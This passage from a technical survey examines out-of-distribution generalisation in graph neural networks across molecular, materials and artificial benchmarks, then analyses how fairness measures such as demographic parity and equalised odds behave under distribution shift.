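Here w is a weight for each prototype and τ sets how sharply the scores differ. Dividing the scores by their sum gives probabilities. Suppose z = (0.8, 0.6), class A has prototypes (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and class B has (0, 1). The dot products with z are 0.8 and 0.96 for class A and 0.6 for class B. With equal weights and τ = 0.2, the probability of class A is 86%.

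During training, the prototypes move slowly towards the graphs of their class. MPHIL also adds two terms to the classification loss. One pulls each graph towards the prototypes of its own class, and the other keeps the prototypes of different classes apart.

MPHIL needs no environment labels and does not infer environments. Its derivation starts from an objective that penalises I(z; E), the information the representation z contains about the environment E. Because E is unknown, Shen and colleagues drop the part of this term that they cannot compute and minimise a lower bound on the original objective. Minimising a lower bound does not guarantee a low value of the objective. If a base matches the label in 90% of the training graphs, prototypes that reflect the base would also separate the classes well, so the theory does not explain why MPHIL would prefer the motif.

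The experiments also suggest that invariance is not the main reason for MPHIL's success. Removing the term that pulls graphs towards their prototypes, which is supposed to provide the invariance, lowered accuracy on the coloured digits from 41.29% to 37.86%, still above ERM's 26.64%. Allowing only one prototype per class lowered it to 20.58%. The ranking was the same on the HIV molecules split by scaffold, where AUROC was 70.61 without the pulling term, 69.55 for ERM and 62.11 with one prototype per class.

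### Artificial shifts and molecules

The table gives average gains over ERM in points, calculated from the scores Shen and colleagues report. The artificial splits are the coloured digits, Motif by base and Motif by size. The molecular splits are the two HIV splits and six from DrugOOD. DrugOOD's IC50 and EC50 datasets use different measures of a molecule's potency, and each has splits by assay, scaffold and size. The last column leaves out the EC50 assay split.

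| Method | Artificial (3 splits) | Molecules (8 splits) | Molecules without EC50 assay (7 splits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 5.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| VREx | 3.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Deep CORAL | 4.3 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| DIR | −1.4 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| GSAT | 4.4 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| CIGA | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| GREA | −1.6 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| GIL | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| IGM | 8.8 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| MoleOOD | – | 1.2 | 0.3 |
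| iMoLD | – | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| GALA | 13.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| EQuAD | 12.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| MPHIL | 13.9 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

(IGM mixes invariant and spurious parts from different graphs. iMoLD separates invariant features within the representation instead of selecting a subgraph, and EQuAD first learns spurious features without labels and then removes them.)

Every method that improved on the artificial splits improved less on molecules. The artificial tasks use accuracy and the molecular ones use AUROC, but the gap is too wide for the difference in metrics to explain. GALA, for example, gained 13.4 points on the artificial splits and 2.4 on molecules.

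The results for molecules also depend heavily on one small dataset, EC50 split by assay, which has 4,978 training molecules. ERM scored 65.27 on it, while GALA, EQuAD and iMoLD all scored above 77. Of the 15 earlier methods, 12 beat ERM on average over all eight molecular splits, but only five do when this split is excluded.

### Which gains exceed the noise?

On the HIV molecules split by scaffold, ERM scored 69.55 with a standard deviation of 2.39, and GREA scored 71.98 with a standard deviation of 2.87. If both averages come from five runs, the standard error of the difference is

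√((2.39² + 2.87²) / 5) = 1.67

The gain of 2.43 points is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. On Motif split by base, IGM scored 74.69 and ERM scored 60.93. That gain of 13.76 points is 3.5 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. But its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 24 points, because there were only five runs and IGM's standard deviation was 8.51 points.

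Testing many methods makes a lucky winner more likely. On the HIV scaffold split, the standard error of one method's average is typically about 1 point. If 15 methods were equally good, the best score would be about 1.7 points above their true average by chance. By comparison, the best earlier method, iMoLD, beat ERM by 2.5 points.

MPHIL's own gains exceed two standard errors on all 11 splits, although the smallest, on IC50 split by scaffold, is only 1.1 points. They are the best evidence in this comparison that a method can beat ERM on molecules, but they come from the method's developers, who tuned its settings for each group of datasets. MPHIL's score on the HIV scaffold split also differs between the main results (74.69) and the detailed ones (73.94).

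### Different scores for the same baseline

A method's gain over ERM also depends on how well ERM does. On Motif split by base under covariate shift, ERM scored 68.66% in GOOD, 60.93% in the comparison by Shen and colleagues, and 63.80% in *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Qiu, Zou and Wang, 2026).

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Of the 13 earlier methods that Shen and colleagues tested on this split, 12 scored above a baseline of 60.93%, but only three (IGM, GALA and EQuAD) scored above a baseline of 68.66%.

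There are several possible causes:

- **The network.** Shen and colleagues used a GIN with four layers and 128 features per node for Motif. Results on Motif-type graphs can depend more on the network than on the training method, as the earlier tests of GSAT found.
- **The validation data.** GOOD's score comes from a copy of the model chosen on OOD validation data. For the HIV size split, Shen and colleagues list a validation set of 4,112 molecules, which is the size of GOOD's ID validation set, not its OOD one. They may have used ID validation for Motif too.
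- **Chance.** Qiu and colleagues' score has a standard deviation of 10.36 points over three runs, so its standard error is about 6 points. It is compatible with both of the other scores.

Shen and colleagues do not test these causes separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

Agreement between papers can be misleading too. On both HIV splits, the two later comparisons match exactly in their scores and standard deviations for ERM, VREx, Deep CORAL and GSAT. Independent runs would almost never match to two decimal places, so at least one of the papers probably reused published figures. For Deep CORAL on IC50 split by size, one paper gives 67.53 and the other 64.53, both with a standard deviation of 0.32. One of these scores is probably a copying error, and the 3-point difference is larger than most of the average gains on molecules in the table above.

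### Changing the network instead

In *Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept ordinary training and changed the network. They started from the GCN used in the GOOD benchmark, altered one component at a time, and tested the changes on 11 node-level splits from GOOD. They chose settings using only in-distribution validation data and ran each model ten times.

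The first change was to add attention, which turns the GCN into a GAT. The GAT beat the GCN on 10 of the 11 splits, and the difference was statistically significant on seven.

The second change was to decouple two operations that a GCN alternates: averaging over neighbours and transforming the features with a learned network. One decoupled model, SGC, does all of the averaging first. Another, APPNP, transforms each node's own features first and then averages the results:

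Z(k+1) = (1 − β) Â Z(k) + β H

Here H contains the transformed features, Z(0) = H, and multiplying by Â averages over neighbours. When β is above 0, each step also mixes some of a node's own transformed features back in. Setting β to 0 removes this mixing, so SGC and APPNP differ only in the order in which they transform features and average over neighbours.

| Change to the GCN | Splits improved | Average gain, covariate shift | Average gain, concept shift |
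|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (GAT) | 10 of 11 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Average, then transform (SGC) | 5 of 11 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Transform, then average (APPNP, β = 0) | 9 of 11 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The order matters only because the transformation is nonlinear. If it were linear, averaging before or after it would give the same result. One possible reason for APPNP's advantage is that its nonlinear part receives only a node's own features, so a change in the links cannot give it unfamiliar inputs. On Arxiv split by degree under concept shift, APPNP gained 5.3 points and SGC lost 3.5, which is consistent with this explanation. But under covariate shift by degree, SGC did slightly better than APPNP. Guo and colleagues offer a different explanation, citing earlier theory that treats decoupled GNNs as spreading known labels through the network, which may reduce overfitting.

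Removing the GCN's final linear layer improved performance on 8 of the 11 splits. Guo and colleagues suggest that this layer adds parameters that fit the class proportions of the training data, but they do not test this directly.

A new network, DGAT, combines attention, decoupling and the removal of the last layer. It had the best OOD score on 9 of the 11 splits, but its lead over the next best network was at most 1.1 points, so the gains from the three changes are evidently not additive.

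Guo and colleagues also compared the effect of the network with that of invariant learning. They trained seven networks with ERM and with EERM, which edits links to create environments, on datasets from the original EERM paper. EERM ran out of memory on the largest dataset and beat ERM in only 10 of 28 comparisons on the other four. On the Bitcoin transactions, the seven networks' scores ranged from 49.19 to 73.09 with ERM. Switching to EERM never changed a network's score by more than about 7 points, and it lowered the score for four of the seven.

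These results cover only node-level tasks. Combining the two approaches may still help, since training DGAT with VREx improved its score on one Twitch split by 7% in relative terms.

### Training for stable predictions

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network whose loss stays low after small changes to its weights. It minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights w:

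largest value of L(w + δ) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

A network in a flat region of the loss should be less sensitive to small differences between training and test data. Qiu and colleagues apply this idea to graphs because some test graphs have representations close to those of training graphs but still get a different prediction.

Instead of changing the weights, they consider changes to the input. The robust radius of a graph is how far the input can move before the prediction changes. It is roughly

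margin / slope of the margin

where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If these scores are 3 and 1 and the margin changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, the radius is about 0.5. Qiu and colleagues found that the radius shrinks during training, while test accuracy rises to a peak and then falls.

The radius is expensive to compute, so they replace it with the energy, which depends only on the class scores S:

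E = −log(e^S₁ + … + e^S_C)

Scores of 4, 0 and 0 give an energy of −4.0, and scores of 1, 0 and 0 give −1.6. Low energy means that at least one class has a high score. Their method, E2A, has three steps:

1. Train a GNN with ERM, together with a generator that produces artificial graph representations for each class.
2. Change the generator's input to raise the energy of these representations, which makes them less like the training data.
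3. Train the model further to give the altered representations low energy and the correct class.

A larger radius does not mean a lower energy for every classifier, although Qiu and colleagues state that it always does. Adding the same number to all of a graph's class scores changes its energy but not its prediction. For example, scores of 4, 0 and 0 have the same margin as scores of 1, −3 and −3, but their energies are −4.0 and −1.0. Step 3 also relies on the altered representation still belonging to its original class, much as methods that edit graphs rely on the label staying the same.

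The table compares E2A with ERM, using averages over three runs.

| Dataset and split | ERM | E2A | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, size | 53.46 | 77.96 | 24.5 |
| Motif, base | 63.80 | 77.43 | 13.6 |
| Digits, colour | 27.82 | 52.17 | 24.4 |
| HIV, scaffold | 69.55 | 73.31 | 3.8 |
| HIV, size | 59.19 | 67.54 | 8.4 |
| Sentence sentiment, length | 80.52 | 83.52 | 3.0 |
| Twitter sentiment, length | 57.04 | 59.33 | 2.3 |

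The gains are again much larger on the artificial shifts. E2A also gained 12.7 points on EC50 split by assay, where many methods in the previous comparison did unusually well. Its lead over the best competing method was about 3 points on Motif split by size and 2 points or less elsewhere.

It is unclear whether flatness is responsible. On Motif split by size, E2A scored 41.63% without the energy term and 49.64% without the classification term, both below ERM. A simpler variant, which perturbs the GNN's representations directly, scored only 28.53%. But its ID scores on Motif by size and HIV by scaffold are identical to ERM's OOD scores, which suggests an error in the reported results. The experiment also did not include the original form of SAM, which changes the weights.

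E2A takes more computation than ERM. With ten steps of energy increase, each round of training took 14.4 seconds, compared with 8.5 for ERM, though prediction took no longer.

### Molecules with extreme properties

A chemist searching for a new material often wants a molecule with a more extreme property than any known one. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this case. It splits molecules by property value rather than by scaffold or size, and puts those with the rarest values, mostly the highest and lowest, in the OOD test set. For each of eight properties in QM9, a dataset of small molecules, the OOD set contains the rarest 10%. Two further datasets cover density and heat of formation.

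Under the definitions used here, this is a covariate shift, because the correct value for a given molecule does not change, though Antoniuk and colleagues call it a concept or label shift. Even a model that finds the right part of the molecule must still predict values outside the range of its training labels.

None of the 15 models generalised well to out-of-distribution (OOD) molecules on all ten properties. Even the best model's average OOD error was three times its in-distribution error. For molecules with property values beyond the training range, many models predicted a value near the edge of that range. The table gives average errors for models given the atoms' positions in space, models given only the graph, and models given the molecule as a text string.

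| Input | Density: ID | Density: OOD | Heat capacity: ID | Heat capacity: OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom positions | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Graph | 0.009 | 0.055 | 0.33 | 2.15 |
| Text | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.49 | 3.02 |

Across all the models, Antoniuk and colleagues found that those with poor ID results also had poor OOD results, while OOD results varied widely among those with good ID results. For density, for example, the graph models had the lowest ID error, but their OOD error was more than twice that of the models that used atom positions. GotenNet, a GNN that uses distances between atoms, had the lowest OOD error on seven of the ten properties.

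Tuning alone sometimes helped a great deal. For Chemprop, a standard GNN for molecules, the best settings reduced the OOD error by 60% for density, 50% for vibrational energy and 23% for heat of formation, but did little for the harder properties. Antoniuk and colleagues chose these settings on the OOD test set, so the figures are optimistic. Even so, the results show that a comparison using settings chosen for ID data can understate how well ordinary training performs on OOD data.

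Labelled examples from the shifted distribution helped more consistently. For each QM9 property, Antoniuk and colleagues kept 5,000 of the 10,000 extreme molecules for testing and added 100 to 5,000 of the rest to the training set. Chemprop's OOD error fell for seven of the eight properties, and the improvement was sizeable even when extreme molecules made up about 4% of the data. The exception was the dipole moment, probably because it depends on how charge is arranged in space, which Chemprop's graphs do not include.

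The extra labels change the problem, because the model no longer has to predict entirely outside its training range. They may also be expensive or impossible to obtain, since a chemist would first have to find some extreme molecules and measure them. BOOM does not test invariant learning, so its results do not show whether extra labels or invariant learning would help more.

### Twelve models for new materials

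*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 GNNs for crystals and other solid materials. Its benchmark, MatUQ, has 1,375 tasks from six datasets. In each task, a model predicts one property, such as stiffness or the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting, and is tested on one unusual material or one group of similar materials held out from training.

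For each dataset, Tan and colleagues give detailed results for the kind of split with the highest average error. The table ranks the models by their average place on these six splits (1 is the lowest error), not on all 1,375 tasks.

| Model | Year | Average place | Best and worst place |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrystalFramer | 2025 | 2.7 | 1, 6 |
| ALIGNN | 2021 | 3.1 | 1, 5 |
| SODNet | 2024 | 4.5 | 1, 10 |
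| SchNet | 2018 | 5.0 | 2, 12 |
| MEGNet | 2019 | 6.1 | 3, 12 |
| DeeperGATGNN | 2022 | 7.1 | 4, 11 |
| iComFormer | 2024 | 7.3 | 2, 9 |
| eComFormer | 2024 | 7.4 | 3, 10 |
| DimeNet++ | 2020 | 7.6 | 3, 12 |
| PotNet | 2023 | 9.0 | 6, 11 |
| CGCNN | 2018 | 9.2 | 4, 11 |
| Matformer | 2022 | 9.2 | 6, 12 |

ALIGNN had the lowest error on three datasets, CrystalFramer on two and SODNet on one. Newer models were not reliably better. SchNet, from 2018, came second on three datasets, ahead of most later models. But its average error on superconducting temperatures was 69.5 million, compared with 61 for ALIGNN, so a model that ranks well on average may still be unsafe to use.

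The two leading models both use detailed geometry. ALIGNN passes messages about the angles between bonds, and CrystalFramer adapts its coordinate system to each atom's surroundings. Models that used atom positions also did best in BOOM. However, the amount of geometric detail does not determine the ranking, since DimeNet++ also uses angles and came ninth.

Tan and colleagues also report that their training method reduces errors by an average of 70.6%. The method uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units, and trains the model to predict its own uncertainty as well as the property. If correct, this would be a far larger gain over ordinary training than on the molecular benchmarks. But for six of the seven models compared, the scores for ordinary training come from an earlier publication, so differences in tuning or software could account for some of the reduction.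 The 70.6% is also an average of errors in different units, so the dataset with the largest numbers has the most influence.

The predicted uncertainties are only a rough guide to which predictions are wrong. Tan and colleagues measured the rank correlation between uncertainty and error, where 1 would mean the most uncertain predictions always have the largest errors. Even with the best uncertainty measure for each dataset, the correlation ranged from 0.15 for superconducting temperatures to 0.61 for the refractive index.

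### Pretraining: expectations and measurements

Graph foundation models are large models trained on many graph datasets and then adapted to a particular task. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Graph Foundation Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey these models as a promising response to distribution shift. They expect models pretrained on varied graphs to learn patterns that stay useful beyond the training data, to rely less on correlations specific to one dataset, and to need fewer labels for a new task.

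GraphFM trains on more than 100 datasets and compresses graphs of any size into a fixed number of vectors. AnyGraph contains several expert networks and sends each graph to the ones that suit it. GraphAny computes the weights of simple linear classifiers directly from a new graph's labelled nodes, so it can handle any number of features and classes.

There is good reason to expect some benefit from pooling datasets. If a base matches the label in 90% of the graphs in one dataset and 10% in another of the same size, it matches only half the time in the pooled data and no longer helps predict the label. But this applies only when the pretraining data includes task labels. Many foundation models instead learn to predict missing links or to give similar representations to related views of a graph. This may teach a model to recognise both motifs and bases without teaching it which one determines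 the label. Adapting the model to a single dataset could then bring the shortcut back. Li and colleagues also warn that datasets with conflicting patterns can interfere with one another, so more data may make a model worse.

The measurements in BOOM are less encouraging than these arguments. Antoniuk and colleagues trained three chemistry models, ChemBERTa, MoLFormer and Regression Transformer, with and without pretraining on large collections of molecules written as text. Pretraining reduced the average ID error by 31% for ChemBERTa, 35% for MoLFormer and 12% for Regression Transformer, but hardly changed the average OOD error for any of them. A measure of how well predictions track the true values among extreme molecules fell by 53% for MoLFormer and 39% for ChemBERTa.

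These three models take text rather than graphs as input, and extreme property values are only one kind of shift, so the result may not hold for graph foundation models in general. In a second experiment, Antoniuk and colleagues pretrained a GNN, Chemprop, to predict one QM9 property and then trained it on another. OOD error fell whenever the two properties were strongly correlated, and rose significantly when their correlation was below 0.35. The pretraining data included the molecules in the later OOD test set, labelled with the first property, so the lower errors are not evidence that pretraining helps with molecules the model has never seen.

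## Why can fairness fail when accuracy holds?

Predictions should be fair across groups defined by a sensitive attribute, which is a personal characteristic such as race, gender or age. A model that keeps its average accuracy on shifted data can still become much less accurate for one group. Even a model that makes no errors in any environment can give one group far more positive predictions than another.

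### Two measures of unfairness

Let s be a sensitive attribute with values 0 and 1, y the true label and ŷ the predicted label. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups in the rate of positive predictions, such as loan approvals:

ΔDP = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|

The equalised odds gap compares how often predictions are correct. It does so separately for each true label and averages the two differences:

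ΔEO = ½ Σ |P(ŷ = y | y, s = 1) − P(ŷ = y | y, s = 0)|, summed over y = 0 and y = 1

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalised odds because they considered demographic parity a poor standard. A lender could approve reliable borrowers in one group and unreliable ones in the other, and ΔDP would still be zero if the approval rates matched. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen by accident when there is little training data on one group.

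### A stable average over unequal groups

Suppose 90% of a network's users belong to a majority group and 10% to a minority. A model is equally accurate for both groups on its training distribution, but not on a new network.

| | Share of users | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 85% | 88% |
| Minority | 10% | 85% | 58% |
| Everyone | 100% | 85% | 85% |

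The overall accuracy after the shift is 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 58 = 85%, so a benchmark that reports only this figure would show no loss. A smaller minority would affect the average even less. If the minority were 1% of users, a gain of 0.3 points for the majority would offset the minority's loss of 27 points.

The effect on ΔDP and ΔEO depends on which errors the model makes. Suppose half of each group has label 1. If errors are equally common for both labels, ΔEO rises from 0 to 30 points, but ΔDP stays at 0 because half of each group still gets a positive prediction. If the model's only errors on the minority are rejections of people with label 1, just 8% of the minority get a positive prediction, compared with 50% of the majority, and ΔDP and ΔEO are both 42 points.

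Ordinary training (ERM) can produce such a model even without a shift. A model that is right for 85% of each group has the same average loss, 0.15, as one that is right for 88% of one group and 58% of the other, so ERM does not favour the fairer model. GroupDRO would favour it if the training data were grouped by the sensitive attribute, because the worst group's loss is 0.15 for the first model and 0.42 for the second. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) also attribute the neglect of minorities to the majority's weight in the average. They add that accuracy for the worst group often stays below the average even with methods designed to prevent this.

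### Perfect predictions and unequal rates

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B have a positive label in every environment. A perfect predictor makes no errors in any environment, so no shift between these environments affects it. Its ΔEO is zero, but its ΔDP is 60 − 40 = 20 points. The table compares it with two other predictors.

| Predictor | Accuracy | ΔDP | ΔEO | Positive predictions that are correct: A, B |
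|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 20 | 0 | 100%, 100% |
| Equal rates of positive predictions | 90% | 0 | 17 | 100%, 80% |
| Right for 80% of each label in each group | 80% | 12 | 0 | 86%, 73% |

To reach a ΔDP of zero, the second predictor wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 people in group A and wrongly accepts 10 of every 100 in group B. No predictor with a ΔDP of zero can be more accurate, because closing a 20-point gap requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 20 points.

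Hardt and colleagues argue that a perfect predictor can hardly count as discriminatory, since its predictions only match what happens. This is less convincing for some labels, such as whether a company hired someone, because a perfect predictor of that label will reproduce any discrimination in the company's past decisions.

The third predictor satisfies equalised odds, but its positive predictions are more reliable for group A. If the groups have different rates of positive labels, an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy equalised odds and also make equally reliable positive predictions for both groups. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) credits this result to 2017 proofs by Kleinberg et al. and Chouldechova.

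An invariant predictor can also have a large ΔEO. If the invariant features predict labels better for group A than for group B, a model might be right for 90% of A and 70% of B in every environment. If the mix of groups and labels also stays the same, the loss is equal across environments and the variance penalty in VREx is zero, but ΔEO is about 20 points. Parity does not ensure invariance either. On the two-class coloured digits, a model that relies on colour could treat two groups of writers identically and still fail when the colours reverse.

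Invariance across environments is therefore a different requirement from parity across groups of people within an environment.

### When the sensitive attribute is the spurious feature

The two requirements can coincide if the sensitive attribute is itself the spurious feature. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, study tasks where the label and the attribute both affect the input. Their example is detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, which also contain signs of the patient's sex. They assume that sex and pneumonia do not cause each other, that a model can recover the signs of pneumonia from the image, and that environments differ only in the proportions of women among sick and among healthy patients.

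The overall loss is then a weighted average of the losses for sick women, sick men, healthy women and healthy men, and a new environment changes only the weights. If the model's scores satisfy equalised odds, sick women and sick men have the same loss, as do healthy women and healthy men, so the overall loss is the same in every environment. Makar and D'Amour also prove that, among predictors with the same loss in every environment, the most accurate one uses only the signs of pneumonia and satisfies equalised odds.

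However, this predictor generally violates demographic parity. In their training data, 30% of patients have pneumonia, and women make up 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. So about 79% of the women and 5% of the men are sick, and a perfect predictor would have a ΔDP of 75 points.

In their experiments, ordinary training worked best on data like the training set, but its performance fell quickly when the relation between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. A method designed to keep the loss constant came closer to equalised odds than one that enforced equalised odds directly. The direct method has to compare men and women separately among sick and healthy patients, and a training batch of 64 images contains only about two sick men on average.

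The result depends on the causal structure. For example, it would not apply unchanged to heart conditions, which look different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults. If the attribute influences the input and the input causes the label, the best invariant predictor may satisfy demographic parity instead.

### Social groups as environments

Arjovsky and colleagues suggested another way to connect the two ideas: treat social groups as the environments. The resulting kind of fairness depends on what the method makes equal across environments. The table shows what four of the earlier methods would achieve if they fully succeeded.

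| Method, with social groups as environments | What becomes equal across groups | Measure that becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| DANN | Representations | ΔDP |
| CIA | Representations of nodes with the same label | ΔEO |
| IRM | Probability of a positive label at a given score | Neither, in general |
| VREx | Average loss | Neither, in general |

The property in the IRM row is called sufficiency. It means that a score of 0.7, for example, indicates the same probability of a positive label in both groups. Liu and colleagues show that the definition of invariant learning matches sufficiency, as a kind of fairness, when the environments are sensitive groups. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) makes a similar link, noting that IRM's penalty reduces violations of sufficiency when the representation is a single number. But as with reliable positive predictions, an imperfect score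 generally cannot satisfy both sufficiency and equalised odds if the groups have different rates of positive labels.

Experiments on graphs usually define environments by attributes such as publication year, molecule size or university. Making a model invariant across these environments does not provide, for race or gender, any of the guarantees in the table.

### How neighbours reveal a group

A GNN can still infer a sensitive attribute from people's connections after the attribute is deleted from their features. If each of a person's ten friends independently has an 80% chance of belonging to that person's group, there is a 97% chance that most of them do. Averaging over neighbours can then preserve or strengthen the differences between groups.

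Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts*, measure how unevenly a node's neighbourhood mixes the two groups. For node i, let p(i) be the share of its neighbourhood in its own group and q(i) the share in the other group, counting the node itself. The sensitive balance degree is

u(i) = |p(i) − q(i)|

and u for the whole graph is the average over all nodes. Despite the name, a high value means an unbalanced neighbourhood. For example, a node with seven neighbours in its own group and two in the other has p = 0.8, q = 0.2 and u = 0.6.

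Suppose a feature averages +1 in group 1 and −1 in group 0, so the feature gap is 2. After one round of averaging, a group 1 node with p = 0.8 has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a group 0 node with the same p has −0.6. The gap has shrunk from 2 to 1.2, a factor of u = 0.6.

| Neighbours in own group | In other group | u | Gap between groups after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
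| 7 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.6 | 1.2, with the signs reversed |

The last row shows why Li and colleagues do not use homophily here. After averaging, the two groups are just as easy to tell apart when people's friends mostly belong to the other group as when they mostly belong to their own.

Their bound on ΔEO takes two steps. For each label y, they match every node in group 1 to the most similar group 0 node with the same label, using the averaged features. Let η(y) be the largest of these distances. If the features follow normal distributions and there are many of them, then roughly

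η(y)² = ζ(σ₁² + σ₀²) + ζu²(μ₁ − μ₀)²

where ζ is the number of features and each group has its own mean μ and variance σ². In the second step, L₁L₂ limits how much the model's output can change per unit of distance between averaged features. This gives

ΔEO ≤ L₁L₂ (η(0) + η(1)) / 2

Suppose there are 18 features with variance 1, a feature gap of 2 and L₁L₂ = 0.1. If u = 0.6, then η² = 36 + 25.9, so η is about 7.9 and ΔEO is at most 79 points. If neighbourhoods are perfectly balanced (u = 0), η is still 6 because of the variance within each group, so the limit only falls to 60 points.

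The variance term is probably too large, because in the proof, averaged features have the same variance as a single node's features. Averaging ten independent values divides their variance by ten, which would reduce the two limits to 54 and 19 points. With this correction, balance matters more than it does in the published formula.

These are upper bounds, so unfairness is possible but not certain when u or the feature gap is large. For example, a model that gives everyone the same prediction has a ΔEO of zero on any graph. In Li and colleagues' experiments on a network of criminal defendants, an ordinary GCN had its highest ΔEO, 14.15 points, on the test community with the smallest feature gap.

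### Moving to another graph

A new graph may have a different u or feature gap, so a model that was fair on its training graph can become unfair. Li and colleagues bound the increase under the assumption that the relation of labels to inputs stays the same. They divide the nodes into four groups by label and sensitive attribute. Within each group, they find the distance from every test node to the most similar training node, using the representations that the GNN has learned. If ε is the largest such distance in a group, then

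ΔEO(test) − ΔEO(training) ≤ L₂ × (sum of the four values of ε)

where L₂ limits how fast the classifier's output changes with the representation. Suppose L₂ = 0.5 and ΔEO is 4 points on the training graph. If ε is 0.04 for three groups and 0.28 for minority members with a positive label, the four values add up to 0.40. ΔEO can then rise by up to 20 points, to 24, and most of this potential increase comes from one group.

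Methods that align representations on average could easily fail to align a minority group's representations. If a tenth of the nodes belong to the minority, only about 1% of randomly chosen pairs consist of two minority nodes. A penalty on the average distance between pairs can therefore be low even when minority nodes in the new graph are far from those in the training graph.

Li and colleagues say they are looking for conditions that are sufficient for fairness on the new graph, not a tight bound. Their bound can be very loose. If accuracy falls by 20 points in all four groups, ΔEO does not change, but the bound allows it to rise by 80 points because the proof adds up the four changes in accuracy.

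The conditions are also not quite sufficient as stated. Suppose one group in the training graph has 90 nodes that the model classifies correctly and 10 that it gets wrong. The new graph contains exact copies of these nodes, half of them copied from the 90 and half from the 10. Every test node has a perfect match, so ε is zero, yet accuracy for the group falls from 90% to 50%. The proof works only if the test nodes are spread evenly over the training nodes they resemble.

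### Distance from the labelled nodes

An earlier paper, *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021), makes this assumption explicit. It bounds a GNN's error on any group of unlabelled nodes within one network. The bound grows with the group's distance from the training nodes, measured in averaged features, and requires the probability of each label to change smoothly with those features. A higher upper bound does not prove a higher error, so Ma and colleagues tested whether error grows with this distance.

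They used three citation networks and four GNNs, with 20 random training nodes per class and 1,000 test nodes. They sorted the test nodes by distance to the nearest training node and divided them into five equal-sized groups. On average over 40 trials, accuracy fell from the nearest group to the farthest for every combination of GNN and network except APPNP on Cora. The trend was similar when they measured distance by the number of links to the nearest training node.

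A network that ignores links showed the same pattern, probably because nearby papers have similar features. When Ma and colleagues added noise to the features to weaken this similarity, the pattern disappeared for that network on two of the three datasets but remained for all four GNNs.

A node's importance within the network, measured by its number of links or its PageRank, did not consistently predict accuracy. PageRank mattered more in the structural splits of Bazhenov and colleagues, but all the training nodes in those splits came from the top half of the ranking, so nodes with a low PageRank also differed from the training data.

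These experiments define groups by their position in the network, but social groups often occupy different parts of a network too. Suppose a model is 85% accurate near the labelled nodes and 60% accurate far from them. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B are near labelled nodes, the model is 80% accurate for A and 65% for B, even though it doesn't use the sensitive attribute. A survey that recruits people through their friends could easily produce labels with this pattern.

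Uneven labelling can also bias predictions towards one class. Ma and colleagues chose well-connected training nodes for one class and peripheral ones for the others. The GNNs then wrongly assigned nodes to the first class more often than they did with even selection, and this effect was much stronger in the GNNs than in the network that ignores links.

### Unusual neighbourhoods

GNNs also tend to be less accurate for nodes whose local homophily is far from the network's average. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (Loveland and Koutra, 2024) examines whether such nodes also suffer more from bias. Homophily here concerns labels, unlike u, which concerns the sensitive attribute.

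They analyse a one-layer GNN that sums over neighbours. Of its n training nodes, k have label 0 and attribute 0, and the rest have label 1 and attribute 1, so the attribute predicts the label perfectly. They then compare two test nodes that both have label 0 but differ in the attribute. The node with attribute 0 gets a higher expected score for the correct label by

(k/n) · μₛ² / (μₗ² + μₛ²) · (1 + d(2(h + α) − 1)) / (1 + d(2h − 1))

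Here d is the number of links per node, h is the network's average homophily, h + α is the homophily of the two test nodes, and μₗ and μₛ are the strengths of the label and attribute signals in the features. The table uses k/n = 0.5, equally strong signals, ten links per node and h = 0.8.

| Local homophily of the test nodes | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 (average) | 0.25 |
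| 0.6 | 0.11 |
| 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.18 |
| 0 | −0.32 |

Loveland and Koutra conclude that the difference grows as nodes move away from the average, but their formula only partly supports this. Nodes with average homophily face a bias of 0.25. As local homophily falls, the bias shrinks and then reverses, exceeding 0.25 in the opposite direction only when local homophily is below 0.1. The formula therefore predicts that a shift in homophily will change how the groups are treated, but not always for the worse.

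Loveland and Koutra built three datasets. In Tolokers-Fair, models predict which of 11,758 crowdworkers the platform banned, and the sensitive attribute is whether a worker's main language is English. In Pokec-Fair, models predict the jobs of 69,949 users of a Slovak social network, and in FB-Penn94-Fair, they predict the majors of 7,016 American students. The sensitive attribute in both is gender. Loveland and Koutra used two splits, a random one and one that put nodes with common levels of local homophily in the training set and nodes with rare levels in the test set.

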